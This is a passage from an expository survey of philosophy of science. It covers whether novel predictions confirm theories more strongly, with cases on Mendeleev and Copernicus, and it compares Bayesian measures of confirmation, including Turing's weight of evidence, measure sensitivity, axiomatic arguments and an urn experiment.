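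Maher thinks that chemists reasoned about Dmitri Mendeleev as we reason about the second person. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight, found that their properties recurred, and claimed that gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements, three of which he described in detail. Chemists were sceptical because they had seen such patterns before. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. Then Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which matched Mendeleev's first description, and four years later Lars Nilson discovered scandium, which matched the second. Chemists now expected the third element to be found, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium. Maher argues that going from 62 known elements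 to 64 is too small a change to explain this new confidence, so chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the last two.

Howson and Franklin (1991), in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, reject the comparison between the coin story and Mendeleev's predictions. The hypothesis in the coin story concerns a person's ability, and it entails the 99 results only if the person named them beforehand. Mendeleev's theory concerns the elements. As Howson later restated the argument, the theory entails the same facts no matter when anyone discovers them, and since chemists had no other explanation, those facts were improbable if the theory was false. On this argument, gallium would have supported the theory just as strongly if chemists had already known about it in 1871.

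This seems right about the theory, provided that Mendeleev could have constructed it without gallium. Maher's count of elements does not settle the matter, because Mendeleev had arranged the table to fit the 62 elements, while gallium fitted a place already in it. Gallium was both new in time and use-novel, so the chemists' reaction cannot show which kind of novelty impressed them. Stephen Brush argued that newness in time played a part in the table's acceptance, but Eric Scerri and Worrall disputed this.

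Maher's explanation better fits Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's density. The periodic pattern did not by itself give that density, so Mendeleev had to estimate it from the neighbouring elements. His success was a reason to trust his way of estimating, and therefore to trust his description of germanium. Even so, Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014) that the order of events does not matter in any scientifically significant way in Maher's account, which he regards as a less well-formulated version of his own.

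### Prediction as a sign of something else

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in a 2004 paper, connect prediction with a familiar problem in statistics. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes exactly through every point is following the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting, and an overfitted curve is usually bad at predicting new points. One remedy, from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores each family of curves by

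log P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that the best straight line has a log probability of −20 and two parameters, and that a wavy curve has −15 and eleven. The line scores −22 and the curve −26, so we should expect the line to predict better, although the curve fits the existing data more closely.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from some of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data from the start and builds a theory to fit it. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not. If we know neither the theories nor how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Philosophers call this weak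 predictivism, because prediction matters only as a sign of some other merit. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each case occurs in real science.

Syrjänen thinks that even these advantages are modest and that accommodating more data can often outweigh them. Annie has more data to build on, and it would be strange to tell scientists to ignore evidence so that they can predict it later. Syrjänen argues that competition produces lucky successes. If many scientists propose many theories over a long period, some theories will make impressive new predictions without being true, and we remember those. Howson makes a similar point with computers that print different sequences of heads and tails. With enough computers, one is bound to match any 99 tosses, even though none of them can predict how a coin will land.

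Roger White argues that predictions matter because scientists never know exactly how reliable their own methods are. A record of successful predictions is evidence about that reliability, even for someone who knows all the other evidence. This is a good reason to take note of predictions, but as evidence about scientists' methods. In the other direction, Finnur Dellsén points out that researchers are less likely to have manipulated or invented data collected before the theory was proposed.

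Syrjänen concludes that novelty is not a virtue in itself and proposes judging how well the theory itself predicts the facts, regardless of when anyone learned them. The four virtues Syrjänen lists are veridicality, specificity, scope and counterfactual depth.

### Copernicus and facts that everyone knew

Vincenzo Crupi offers a different test that also ignores history, which he calls logical predictivism in a paper for Ternullo and Antonelli's *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science*. He develops it further in a chapter of Frigg, Alexander and colleagues' *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025). A fact E strongly confirms H if three conditions hold:

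- H, together with some other observable facts, entails E;
- H alone does not entail E;
- E and those other facts are logically independent.

The theory has to connect observations, so that we can deduce one from others. It does not matter whether anyone already knew the deduced observation, or whether the theory's author hoped to explain it.

Crupi applies this to the choice between Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, and the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who put the Earth there. Around 1600, astronomers could make either system fit the known facts, and many historians and philosophers have concluded that Kepler and Galileo were merely lucky to choose the right one. Crupi lists nine long-known facts that he thinks favoured Copernicus. Three of them show how the argument works:

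- Planets sometimes stop and move backwards against the stars for a while. If the Earth is itself a planet circling the Sun, any other planet must appear to do this when one overtakes the other.
- Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Each lines up with the Sun at intervals of less than a year. A planet outside the Earth's orbit cannot do this, because the Earth takes more than a year to lap it. So both must be inside the Earth's orbit, where nobody on Earth could see them opposite the Sun.
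- Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always move backwards when they are opposite the Sun. Each sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun, which shows that it lies outside the Earth's orbit, and the Earth overtakes an outer planet by passing between it and the Sun.

The core of Ptolemy's system, the claim that the Sun and planets circle a stationary Earth in some combination of circular motions, yields none of these connections. Astronomers made the system fit the facts by choosing the sizes and speeds of the circles. Once these are specified, the full system entails the facts by itself, so the second condition fails.

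The astronomer Christopher Clavius objected in 1581 that Copernicus's success in fitting the observations proved little, since true conclusions can follow from false premises. Kepler replied in 1596 that a Copernican could also "infer one phenomenon from another". Clavius was right about the logic, but Crupi thinks he overlooked the difference between fitting the facts and connecting them.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as the core of a theory. In Tycho Brahe's system, the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, so the planets' positions seen from the Earth are the same as in Copernicus's system. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's. But if we count "the planets circle the Sun" as part of Tycho's core, the same connections follow, and the nine facts no longer favour Copernicus over Tycho. Crupi also concedes that a contrived theory could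 satisfy his conditions by including "if these facts, then E", though he thinks this does not affect the historical case.

Crupi himself raises a further difficulty. Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew these facts, yet by the usual account it won little support. If the facts strongly favoured Copernicus's theory, they should have favoured Aristarchus's too. Crupi prefers the historian Lucio Russo's answer that later Greek astronomers did take up the system, in works now lost, but this is far from the mainstream view. Christián Carman instead argues that Aristarchus's theory was not essentially the same as Copernicus's. If so, evidence for one need not support the other.

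## Measures of how much evidence confirms a theory

Suppose that evidence raises the probability of one theory from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of another from 0.01 to 0.10. The first theory gained more, 0.4 compared with 0.09. But the second is now ten times as probable as it was, while the first is less than twice as probable. To decide which received more support, we need a measure of confirmation, a function of probabilities that quantifies how much evidence E confirms theory H. Philosophers have proposed many such measures, which give different answers even in simple cases.

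### Four measures

Most of the debate concerns four measures. Each is positive if E raises the probability of H, negative if E lowers it, and 0 if E leaves it unchanged.

- D, the difference measure, is the change in the probability of H: D = P(H|E) − P(H).
- R, the log ratio measure, depends on how many times as probable H becomes: R = log[P(H|E) / P(H)].
- L, the log likelihood ratio, compares the probability of E if H is true with its probability if H is false: L = log[P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].
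- Z is the share of the possible change that E brings about. If E raises the probability of H, Z = D / (1 − P(H)). If E lowers it, Z = D / P(H).

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so log 1 is 0, log 10 is 1 and log 100 is 2. Using logarithms in R and L changes the score for irrelevant evidence from 1 to 0 and lets us add scores where we would otherwise multiply ratios.

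L does not mention the probability of H, but it does say how much E changes the odds on H. The odds are P(H) divided by P(not-H), so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. Bayes' theorem then becomes:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

L is the logarithm of the factor by which E multiplies the odds.

The four measures rank the same three cases in four different ways:

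| Case | Probability of H | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | from 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| b | from 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| c | from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Order, strongest first | | a, then b and c tied | b, a, c | b and c tied, then a | c, a, b |

D depends only on how many points the probability of H rises. R tends to be higher for hypotheses that started out improbable, because a probability that starts at 0.9 cannot double. Z measures the share of the doubt about H that E removed. That share is nine-tenths in case c, where the probability that H is false fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but close to zero in case b.

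L gives cases b and c the same value because the change in not-H in case c is the reverse of the change in H in case b. When H rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in case c, not-H falls from 0.10 to 0.01, whereas H rises from 0.01 to 0.10 in case b. The odds on H grow elevenfold in both cases and ninefold in case a. L also equals R for H minus R for not-H. In case b, the probability of not-H hardly changes, so R and L nearly agree. In case c, not-H becomes ten times less probable, a change that L includes and R leaves out.

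Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, obtained Z by dividing other measures by the value each would have had if E had entailed H or, for unfavourable evidence, refuted it. In case a, D is 0.4 and would have been 0.5 if E had entailed H, which gives 0.8. The measure P(H|E) / P(H) − 1 is 0.8 and would have been 1, which also gives 0.8. They showed that seven measures all become Z when rescaled this way.

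### Weight of evidence

Codebreakers used L during the Second World War. Alan Turing headed the section at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, that attacked the German navy's Enigma messages. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, he explained the method by asking whether a certain man had died of heart failure. He made up the figures. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1/4. We then learn three facts:

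- The man died in bed, as do 2/3 of those who die of heart failure and 1/4 of other men. This multiplies the odds by 8/3.
- His father died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of the first group and 1/6 of the second. This multiplies them by 2.4.
- His bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 and 1/20. This multiplies them by 10.

If the three facts are independent of one another within each group, the factors multiply to 64. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

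A codebreaker might have thousands of factors to multiply, so Turing added their base-10 logarithms instead. He called the unit a ban and a tenth of it a deciban. The three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, 18.1 in all. The starting odds of 1/4 are −6 decibans, so the total is 12.1, which again gives odds of about 16.

In one type of cipher that Turing discusses, the sender moves every letter in a column the same number of places along the alphabet. A codebreaker tries a shift and looks at the letters that result. E makes up 11.6 per cent of Turing's sample of English, so an E is about 3.3 times as probable if the shift is right as if it is wrong, and scores 5 decibans. A Q scores −13. The codebreaker looks up each letter's score in a table and adds up the scores for the column, without having to think about probabilities.

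I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his later career promoting the idea. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) he explained, as he could not earlier, that the ban was named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. His 1950 book, which called the measure "weight of evidence", traced the unit to the decibels of acoustics and left out Banbury, as Zabell points out in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (2023).

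Good's basic rule is that the logarithm of the initial odds plus the weight of evidence equals the logarithm of the final odds. In the breast cancer screening example, a positive result adds 10 decibans because it is ten times as probable with cancer as without it, and a second, independent positive result adds another 10. But the second result raises the probability of cancer much more than the first, so D rates it five times as strong (0.41 compared with 0.08). R rates the first as stronger (0.96 compared with 0.74).

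One deciban raises even odds to about 5 to 4, or a probability of 0.5 to about 0.56. Good thought this was about the smallest change in evidence that people can sense, and he hoped that doctors and lawyers would learn to reason in such units. His example in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six scores 3 decibans for loading, and every other throw scores about 1 against it. Six throws produce on average one six and a total of about −2 if the die is fair, or two sixes and a total of about +2 if it is loaded. Turing had noticed that the average weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, and he used such averages to judge in advance how much a codebreaking method would yield.

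Weight of evidence does not depend on the starting probability of H, but it can depend on other starting probabilities. Suppose the die can be loaded in two ways, one that makes a six come up a third of the time and another that makes it come up half the time. A six is then two or three times as probable as with a fair die. If both kinds of loading are equally probable, the factor in favour of "the die is loaded" is the average, 2.5. If the heavier loading is three times as probable as the lighter one, the factor is the weighted average, 2.75. Zabell describes codebreakers taking such weighted averages when they did not know what type of message they had.

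For a scientific theory H, the hardest probability to estimate is usually P(E|not-H). If H entails E, P(E|H) is simply 1. But P(E|not-H) is an average over every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of, weighted by how probable each rival is. Dorling had to estimate such an average for the rivals to Newton's theory.

### When two measures count as one

Rudolf Carnap discussed another measure besides D:

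P(H and E) − P(H) × P(E)

Carnap's measure is the probability that H and E are both true minus what that probability would be if they were independent. It equals D, the rise in the probability of H, multiplied by P(E), so the same rise scores higher if E was more probable. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.2 if P(E) was 0.5, but only 0.04 if P(E) was 0.1. Carnap's measure can therefore rank two cases differently from D.

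In 1952 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed

[P(E|H) − P(E|not-H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not-H)]

which runs from −1 if E refutes H to 1 if E entails H. This looks new, but it depends only on the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is x, the measure is (x − 1) / (x + 1), which increases whenever x does. The elevenfold change in cases b and c scores 0.83, and the ninefold change in case a scores 0.80. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure therefore always ranks cases in the same order as L, although the numbers are different.

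Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they always rank cases in the same order, including ties, where a case is a hypothesis and some evidence for it. R is ordinally equivalent to the plain ratio P(H|E) / P(H), and changing the base of the logarithms in R or L does not change the order either.

Crupi and colleagues collected eight measures, no two of which always rank cases in the same order. They illustrated this with four cases in which the probability of H rises from 0.02 to 0.32, from 0.15 to 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.70 to 0.98. With the values of P(E) they chose, each measure ranks the four cases in a different order. R ranks the rise from 0.02 highest, D the rise from 0.15, Carnap's measure the rise from 0.50 and Z the rise from 0.70.

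Philosophers usually treat ordinally equivalent measures as the same measure. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that this has a drawback, because an ordering does not show how large the differences are. On L, likelihood ratios of 100 and 1,000 differ by 10 decibans, the same as ratios of 1 and 10. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, ratios of 100 and 1,000 score almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998.

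Vassend points out that ordinally equivalent measures can also rank experiments differently by their averages. Suppose that H is true and we can run one of two experiments. The first is certain to give a likelihood ratio of 10. The second is equally likely to give a ratio of 1,000 or about 1/2. The second has the higher average on L, 13.5 decibans compared with 10, but the first has the higher average on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, 0.82 compared with 0.33. So anyone who chooses experiments by their average weight of evidence, as Turing did, cannot swap L for a measure that is only ordinally equivalent to it.

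### Measure sensitivity

The measures differ only in how strongly E confirms H, not in whether it does, as Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II*. But many arguments in the philosophy of science are about the strength of confirmation. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, Fitelson (1999) examined seven well-known arguments and found that all of them work on some measures and fail on others. Their proponents had often not said which measure they were assuming.

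The reply to the problem of irrelevant conjunction is one example, since it works on D but fails on R.

The same thing happens with the emeralds. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" has a prior probability of 0.1, the hypothesis that only the examined ones are green and the rest are blue has a prior of 0.001, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2. The evidence makes each hypothesis five times as probable, so they receive equal support by R. By D, the first gains a hundred times as much support as the second, 0.4 compared with 0.004. A philosopher who says that green emeralds support the first hypothesis more is relying on D, L, Z or a similar measure.

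Carnap's measure can conflict with the usual probabilistic view that a white shoe is evidence that all ravens are black, but much weaker evidence than a black raven. The measure multiplies the rise in the hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, which a black raven would raise to 0.6 and something neither black nor a raven, such as the shoe, would raise only to 0.501. Suppose also that the next thing we see has a probability of 0.001 of being a black raven and 0.5 of being neither black nor a raven. Carnap's measure is then 0.0001 for the raven and 0.0005 for the shoe, so the shoe confirms the hypothesis five times as strongly.

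D, R, L and Z all avoid this result. For one hypothesis with a fixed starting probability, each measure rises whenever P(H|E) rises, so all four agree about which of two observations would support the hypothesis more. The argument that a gene found in tigers and elephants is better evidence than one found in tigers and lions therefore doesn't depend on which of the four is used. The measures can disagree when an argument compares the support for two hypotheses, or for one hypothesis at two stages of an inquiry, as with the two positive tests for cancer.

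### No measure makes every argument valid

All seven arguments Fitelson examined are valid on D, so his results left open the option of avoiding the problem by adopting D. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013), compared nine measures on four arguments and showed that no single measure makes all four valid.

Two of the four are the replies about irrelevant conjunction and about ravens. A third is the idea that confirmation extends deductive logic, which goes back to Carnap. Nothing can support a conclusion better than a proof of it, so a measure should give its highest value whenever E entails H and its lowest whenever E refutes H.

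The remaining argument comes from the philosopher Franz Huber, who asked why anyone should want well-confirmed theories and answered that preferring them can lead us to the most informative of the true theories. Huber measures how informative a hypothesis is by the probability that it is false, since a more informative hypothesis rules out more possibilities. The argument requires that when two hypotheses are about equally probable given the evidence, the more informative one gets the higher confirmation score.

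Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure gets the same verdicts as L:

| Requirement | D | R | L | Z | Carnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant claim added to H weakens favourable evidence | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An irrelevant claim added to H weakens unfavourable evidence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Evidence that makes H more probable confirms it more | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Proof and refutation get the highest and lowest scores | no | no | yes | yes | no |
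| Of two hypotheses about equally probable after E, the more informative gains more | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Crupi and Tentori would drop the requirement about unfavourable evidence, but no measure could satisfy the remaining requirements, because the last two contradict each other. Suppose that we draw the jack of hearts from a pack of 52 cards. This proves both "the card is a jack", which had a probability of 1/13, and "the card is red", which had a probability of 1/2. If proof always earns the highest score, the two hypotheses must tie, as they do on L and Z. But Huber's requirement gives "jack" the higher score, because both hypotheses now have a probability of 1 and "jack" was the more informative. D also scores "jack" higher (0.92 compared with 0.5).

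Anyone who thinks there is one correct measure therefore has to give up at least one of the four arguments. According to Brössel, one can keep three of them by choosing either D or L. Either choice keeps the replies about irrelevant conjunction and ravens, but choosing D also keeps Huber's argument, while choosing L keeps the parallel with deductive logic. Deciding between D and L requires a further reason to prefer one.

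According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Howson, see the variety of measures as a reason to doubt that there is a numerical theory of confirmation at all. James Joyce and others instead accept several measures because they think these capture different and equally legitimate ideas of evidence. Carnap had noticed that scientists sometimes carry on a "vehement but futile controversy" until they realise that they have been using one word for two things. Brössel finds Joyce's view attractive but thinks its defenders must still show that a theory of confirmation needs at least two measures, and give a rule for excluding the ones it does not need. Without such a rule, people could defend almost any comparison of strength by picking a measure that agrees with it.

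## Arguments for choosing one measure

Philosophers who want a single correct measure usually argue for it axiomatically. They state conditions that any good measure should meet, then prove which measures meet them. The proofs are ordinary mathematics, so the disagreement is about which conditions to accept.

Most measures satisfy two conditions. The first, formality, is that the support E gives H depends only on the probabilities of H, of E, and of both together. The second, final probability, is that whichever of two pieces of evidence leaves a hypothesis more probable supports it more, and if both leave it equally probable, they support it equally. Carnap's measure, which can rate a white shoe above a black raven as evidence that all ravens are black, breaks the second condition.

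D, R, L and Z meet both conditions, but so does P(H|E), which measures firmness. We can exclude it by also requiring that evidence with no content, such as "the card is either black or not black", support every hypothesis equally. P(H|E) violates this requirement because, with such evidence, it equals the prior probability of H, which differs from one hypothesis to another.

### Three conditions that conflict

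The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three further conditions. Each seems reasonable, but no two of them are compatible if we keep formality and final probability. If we treat ordinally equivalent measures as one, each condition singles out one measure:

- D: if H1 and H2 cannot both be true, E supports "H1 or H2" more than it supports H1 when E raises the probability of H2, less when E lowers it, and equally when E does neither.
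- R: of two hypotheses, E gives more support to the one that makes E more probable. This is the law of likelihood.
- L: if two pieces of evidence are independent of each other when H is true and also when H is false, the support that one gives H does not depend on whether we have already learned the other. This is modularity.

The proof for R shows how such results work. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio P(H|E) / P(H) equals P(E|H) / P(E). This ratio is 3 in each of three cases. In the first, the probability of H rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and P(E) is 0.2. In the second, the probability of H rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and P(E) is 0.3. In the third, it also rises from 0.3 to 0.9, but P(E) is 0.2. The first and third cases have the same P(E) and the same P(E|H), 0.6, so they get the same score by the law of likelihood. The second and third have the same initial and final probabilities of H, so they get the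 same score by the final probability condition. The first and second must therefore get the same score too. Similar steps work for any other ratio, so the score depends on the ratio alone.

Examples make each condition look less obvious. For the first, suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.10 and the probability that she has a common one instead from 0.50 to 0.51. The probability that she has one or the other rises by 0.10, so by D the test is slightly better evidence for "one or the other" than for the rare disease. But the odds on the rare disease are multiplied by 11, while the odds on "one or the other" are multiplied by only 1.5. Anyone who thinks the test is mainly evidence for the rare disease will reject the first condition.

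Suppose we learn that a card drawn from an ordinary pack is black. The hypotheses "it is black" and "it is the seven of spades" both make this evidence certain. By the law of likelihood, the evidence therefore supports them equally, which is strange because it proves the first and leaves the second with a probability of 1/26.

Modularity requires the two positive tests for breast cancer to count equally, which anyone who prefers D will reject.

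### Symmetries

Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, tried to narrow the field with simpler questions. Does E support H as strongly as not-E would undermine it? Does E support H as strongly as H supports E? Does E support H as strongly as it undermines not-H? They answered no, no and yes, using the seven of spades for the first two answers. These are the scores on the four measures:

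| Evidence | Hypothesis | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven of spades | black | 0.50 | 0.30 | infinite | 1 |
| not the seven of spades | black | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| black | seven of spades | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| seven of spades | red | −0.50 | minus infinity | minus infinity | −1 |

Learning that the card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is some other card gives almost no evidence about its colour. All four measures agree on this, so the first question doesn't help to choose among them. It does exclude a measure that the philosopher David Christensen has used, S = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E), which gives the two findings equal and opposite values, 0.51 and −0.51.

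R fails the second question because it gives the first and third rows the same score. By Bayes' theorem, this holds for any pair of statements. R also fails the third question, because its scores for the first and last rows should be equal and opposite but are not. D, L and Z pass all three, though Eells and Fitelson did not consider Z.

They admit that they have no definitive argument for their third answer, but they defend it because two rival hypotheses share a fixed amount of belief, so whatever one gains the other must lose. This is true of differences in probability, which D measures. A defender of R can accept this and still hold that the same loss counts for more when the hypothesis was already improbable.

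Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza (2010), in *Medidas de apoyo evidencial*, defend R and object that the decisive examples in this way of arguing involve evidence that proves or refutes a hypothesis, although probabilities were meant to handle evidence that does neither. They add that L is strictly undefined when E entails H, because its formula then divides by zero. Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of L avoids the division by zero by giving such cases a score of 1. On the first objection, Eells and Fitelson point out that the comparisons still hold if we learn about the card from an assistant who is very reliable but can make mistakes.

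The main disagreement is about prior probabilities. Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza think that the support E gives H should not depend on how probable H was initially. If so, the tie between "black" and "the seven of spades" is correct, and our sense that "black" gained more support reflects its final probability. Most philosophers in this debate find this result unacceptable. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets R aside and keeps D, L and Z as candidates.

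### Z as partial entailment

Crupi and colleagues settle questions of symmetry by asking what deductive logic does. Entailment is reversible only if we also negate both statements. "It is the seven of spades" entails "it is black", so "it is not black" entails "it is not the seven of spades", but "it is black" does not entail "it is the seven of spades". Refutation is reversible as it stands: if "it is an ace" rules out "it is a king", then "it is a king" rules out "it is an ace". They want support and its opposite to follow the same patterns:

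- if E supports H, it does so exactly as strongly as not-H supports not-E;
- if E counts against H, it does so exactly as strongly as H counts against E.

Crupi and Tentori proved in 2013 that, given formality and final probability, only Z and measures ordinally equivalent to it meet both conditions. Rewriting the formula for Z shows why it does. When E supports H,

Z = 1 − P(E and not-H) / [P(E) × P(not-H)]

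E entails H when "E and not-H" is impossible. The fraction compares the probability of this exception with what it would be if E and H had nothing to do with each other. Z is therefore the share of the expected exceptions that the connection between E and H removes. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if E entails H. Replacing E with not-H, and H with not-E, only swaps the two factors in the denominator. When E counts against H,

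Z = P(E and H) / [P(E) × P(H)] − 1

and exchanging E and H changes nothing.

Crupi and colleagues test this idea on evidence that falls short of proof. One machine reports whether a card is an ace and another whether it is a face card (a jack, queen or king), and each is right 95 per cent of the time. A report of an ace lowers the probability of a report of a face card from 0.26 to 0.14, and a report of a face card lowers the probability of a report of an ace from 0.12 to 0.06. Z is −0.47 whichever report is the evidence. D is −0.12 when the evidence is the report of an ace and −0.06 when it is the report of a face card, and L is −3.4 and −3.0 decibans respectively. The two reports are nearly incompatible, and Crupi and colleagues see no reason why the evidence should be stronger in one direction than in the other.

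Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New Argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, answer that L treats complete refutation symmetrically, and that this is arguably enough for a generalisation of logic. This seems a fair reply, because deductive logic fixes the scores only at the extremes, and several measures could share those scores and differ in between.

### Airliners and gliders

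Several arguments for L start from an example by the philosopher George Schlesinger. Engineers believe that a type of airliner has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection reveals a flaw that makes it 1 in 100. Soldiers who land by glider behind enemy lines learn that bad weather has raised their risk of dying from 26 to 27 per cent. Schlesinger thinks that the inspection is obviously much stronger evidence for a crash than the weather is for a death. D rates the weather slightly higher, at 0.01 against 0.00999, and Z also rates it higher, at 0.0135 against 0.00999. R and L rate the inspection far higher, because it multiplies the probability and the odds of a crash by about ten million.

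José Zalabardo used this example against D in 2009. To eliminate R as well, he proposed comparing two hypotheses that make their own evidence equally probable. In his view, the better supported hypothesis should be the one whose evidence would have been less probable if that hypothesis were false.

Glass and McCartney noticed that this condition conflicts with the intuition about the airliner. Suppose each of two hypotheses gives its evidence a probability of 19/20. The evidence for the first would have a probability of 1/40 if that hypothesis were false, and the corresponding figure for the second is 1/30. The evidence raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 2/3 to 76/77 and that of the second from 1/10 to 19/25. According to Zalabardo's condition and L, the first is better confirmed, since its likelihood ratio is 38 and the second's is 28.5. But the second became more than seven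 times as probable and the first only about one and a half times, so anyone who shares the intuition about the airliner should judge the second better confirmed.

Their solution is to apply the condition only when both hypotheses are assessed on the same evidence. L meets this weaker condition if we set aside hypotheses that the evidence refutes. R breaks it, and Z breaks it when the evidence is unfavourable.

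The weaker condition makes confirmation depend partly on how probable the hypotheses were initially. When two hypotheses make the same favourable evidence equally probable, that evidence is always less probable if the initially more probable hypothesis is false, so the condition requires that hypothesis to be confirmed more. When the evidence is unfavourable, the condition requires the initially more probable hypothesis to be disconfirmed more. For example, H must be disconfirmed more than "H and C", where C is irrelevant. Crupi and Tentori wanted the two to be disconfirmed equally, so that Dr. Cheap could not protect a failing hypothesis by adding unrelated claims to it. Z gives this result, which its defenders count as one of its main merits and Glass and McCartney count as a fault.

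William Roche raises a broader objection in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*. Glass and McCartney say they want to measure how much E increases the probability of H. Roche takes an increase to be a distance between P(H|E) and some other probability of H, distinguishes four versions of this idea, and argues that L is inadequate on all of them. Glass and McCartney's own example shows the difficulty, since L is higher for the hypothesis whose probability rose by 0.32 than for the one whose probability rose by 0.66. L may still measure something important, but "increase in probability" describes it poorly.

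Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, defends L differently, based on the kind of scale a measure should provide. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Vassend argues that if we want at least an interval scale for confirmation, the logarithmic form of L is the only good candidate.

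A defender of D can object that D's scores also add up, since a rise of 0.1 followed by a rise of 0.2 is a rise of 0.3. But unlike D, L also gives equal steps to equally good tests, wherever the probability starts. This is an advantage if we want to measure the quality of a test, but not if we want to know how far a result should change someone's mind.

### Conflicting evidence and the search for truth

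Z has a problem of its own when evidence conflicts. Suppose H has a probability of 0.5, and one witness's testimony scores 0.5 for it on Z and another's scores −0.5. If we hear the favourable witness first, H goes halfway to 1, reaching 0.75, and then halfway to 0, ending at 0.375. If we hear the unfavourable witness first, H falls to 0.25 and then rises halfway to 1, ending at 0.625. But the final probability cannot depend on the order in which we learn the same two facts. So at least one witness's score must depend on whether we have already heard the other, even if their errors are independent. The same happens with any two scores of opposite sign. On L, each witness multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the order makes no difference.

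Fitelson, a long-standing advocate of L, also argued in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021) that Z faces a serious difficulty. Igor Douven's *Tracking Confirmation* (2021) relies less on intuitions about cards and aircraft. It starts from the idea that we want evidence to be a discriminating indicator of truth, and uses computer simulations to test how well each measure predicts the extent to which a piece of evidence is one. Some measures did markedly better than others. This counts against the view that the choice of measure is arbitrary, although the best measure for this purpose need not be the best for every other.

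### How people judge support

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson published an experiment in 2007 that compared the measures with people's judgements. For each of 26 participants, they secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The participant watched ten random draws, without replacement, and judged how strongly each ball supported or undermined the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B.

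The measures predict different patterns. A first black ball raises the probability of urn A from 0.50 to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.81. By D, the second ball is weaker evidence than the first (0.14 compared with 0.17). By L it is slightly stronger, and by Z it is clearly stronger (0.42 compared with 0.33).

The researchers first found that L fitted the judgements better than several rivals, including D. Crupi and colleagues then added Z and compared nine measures on the same data. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the judgements and the scores on each measure, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. These are some of the averages:

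| Measure | Hypothesis: urn A | Hypothesis: urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| L | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| P(E\|H) − P(E\|not-H) | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| P(H\|E) | 0.488 | 0.508 |

P(H|E) did worst, so the participants were not simply reporting how probable each urn had become. They seem to have distinguished support from firmness. Z did slightly better than L, predicting better for 18 of the 26 people, but the difference was of borderline significance for urn B and not significant for urn A. The correlations also depend on how we write a measure. Crupi and colleagues used Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of L and left the logarithm out of R. Other versions would have ranked the draws identically but given different correlations.

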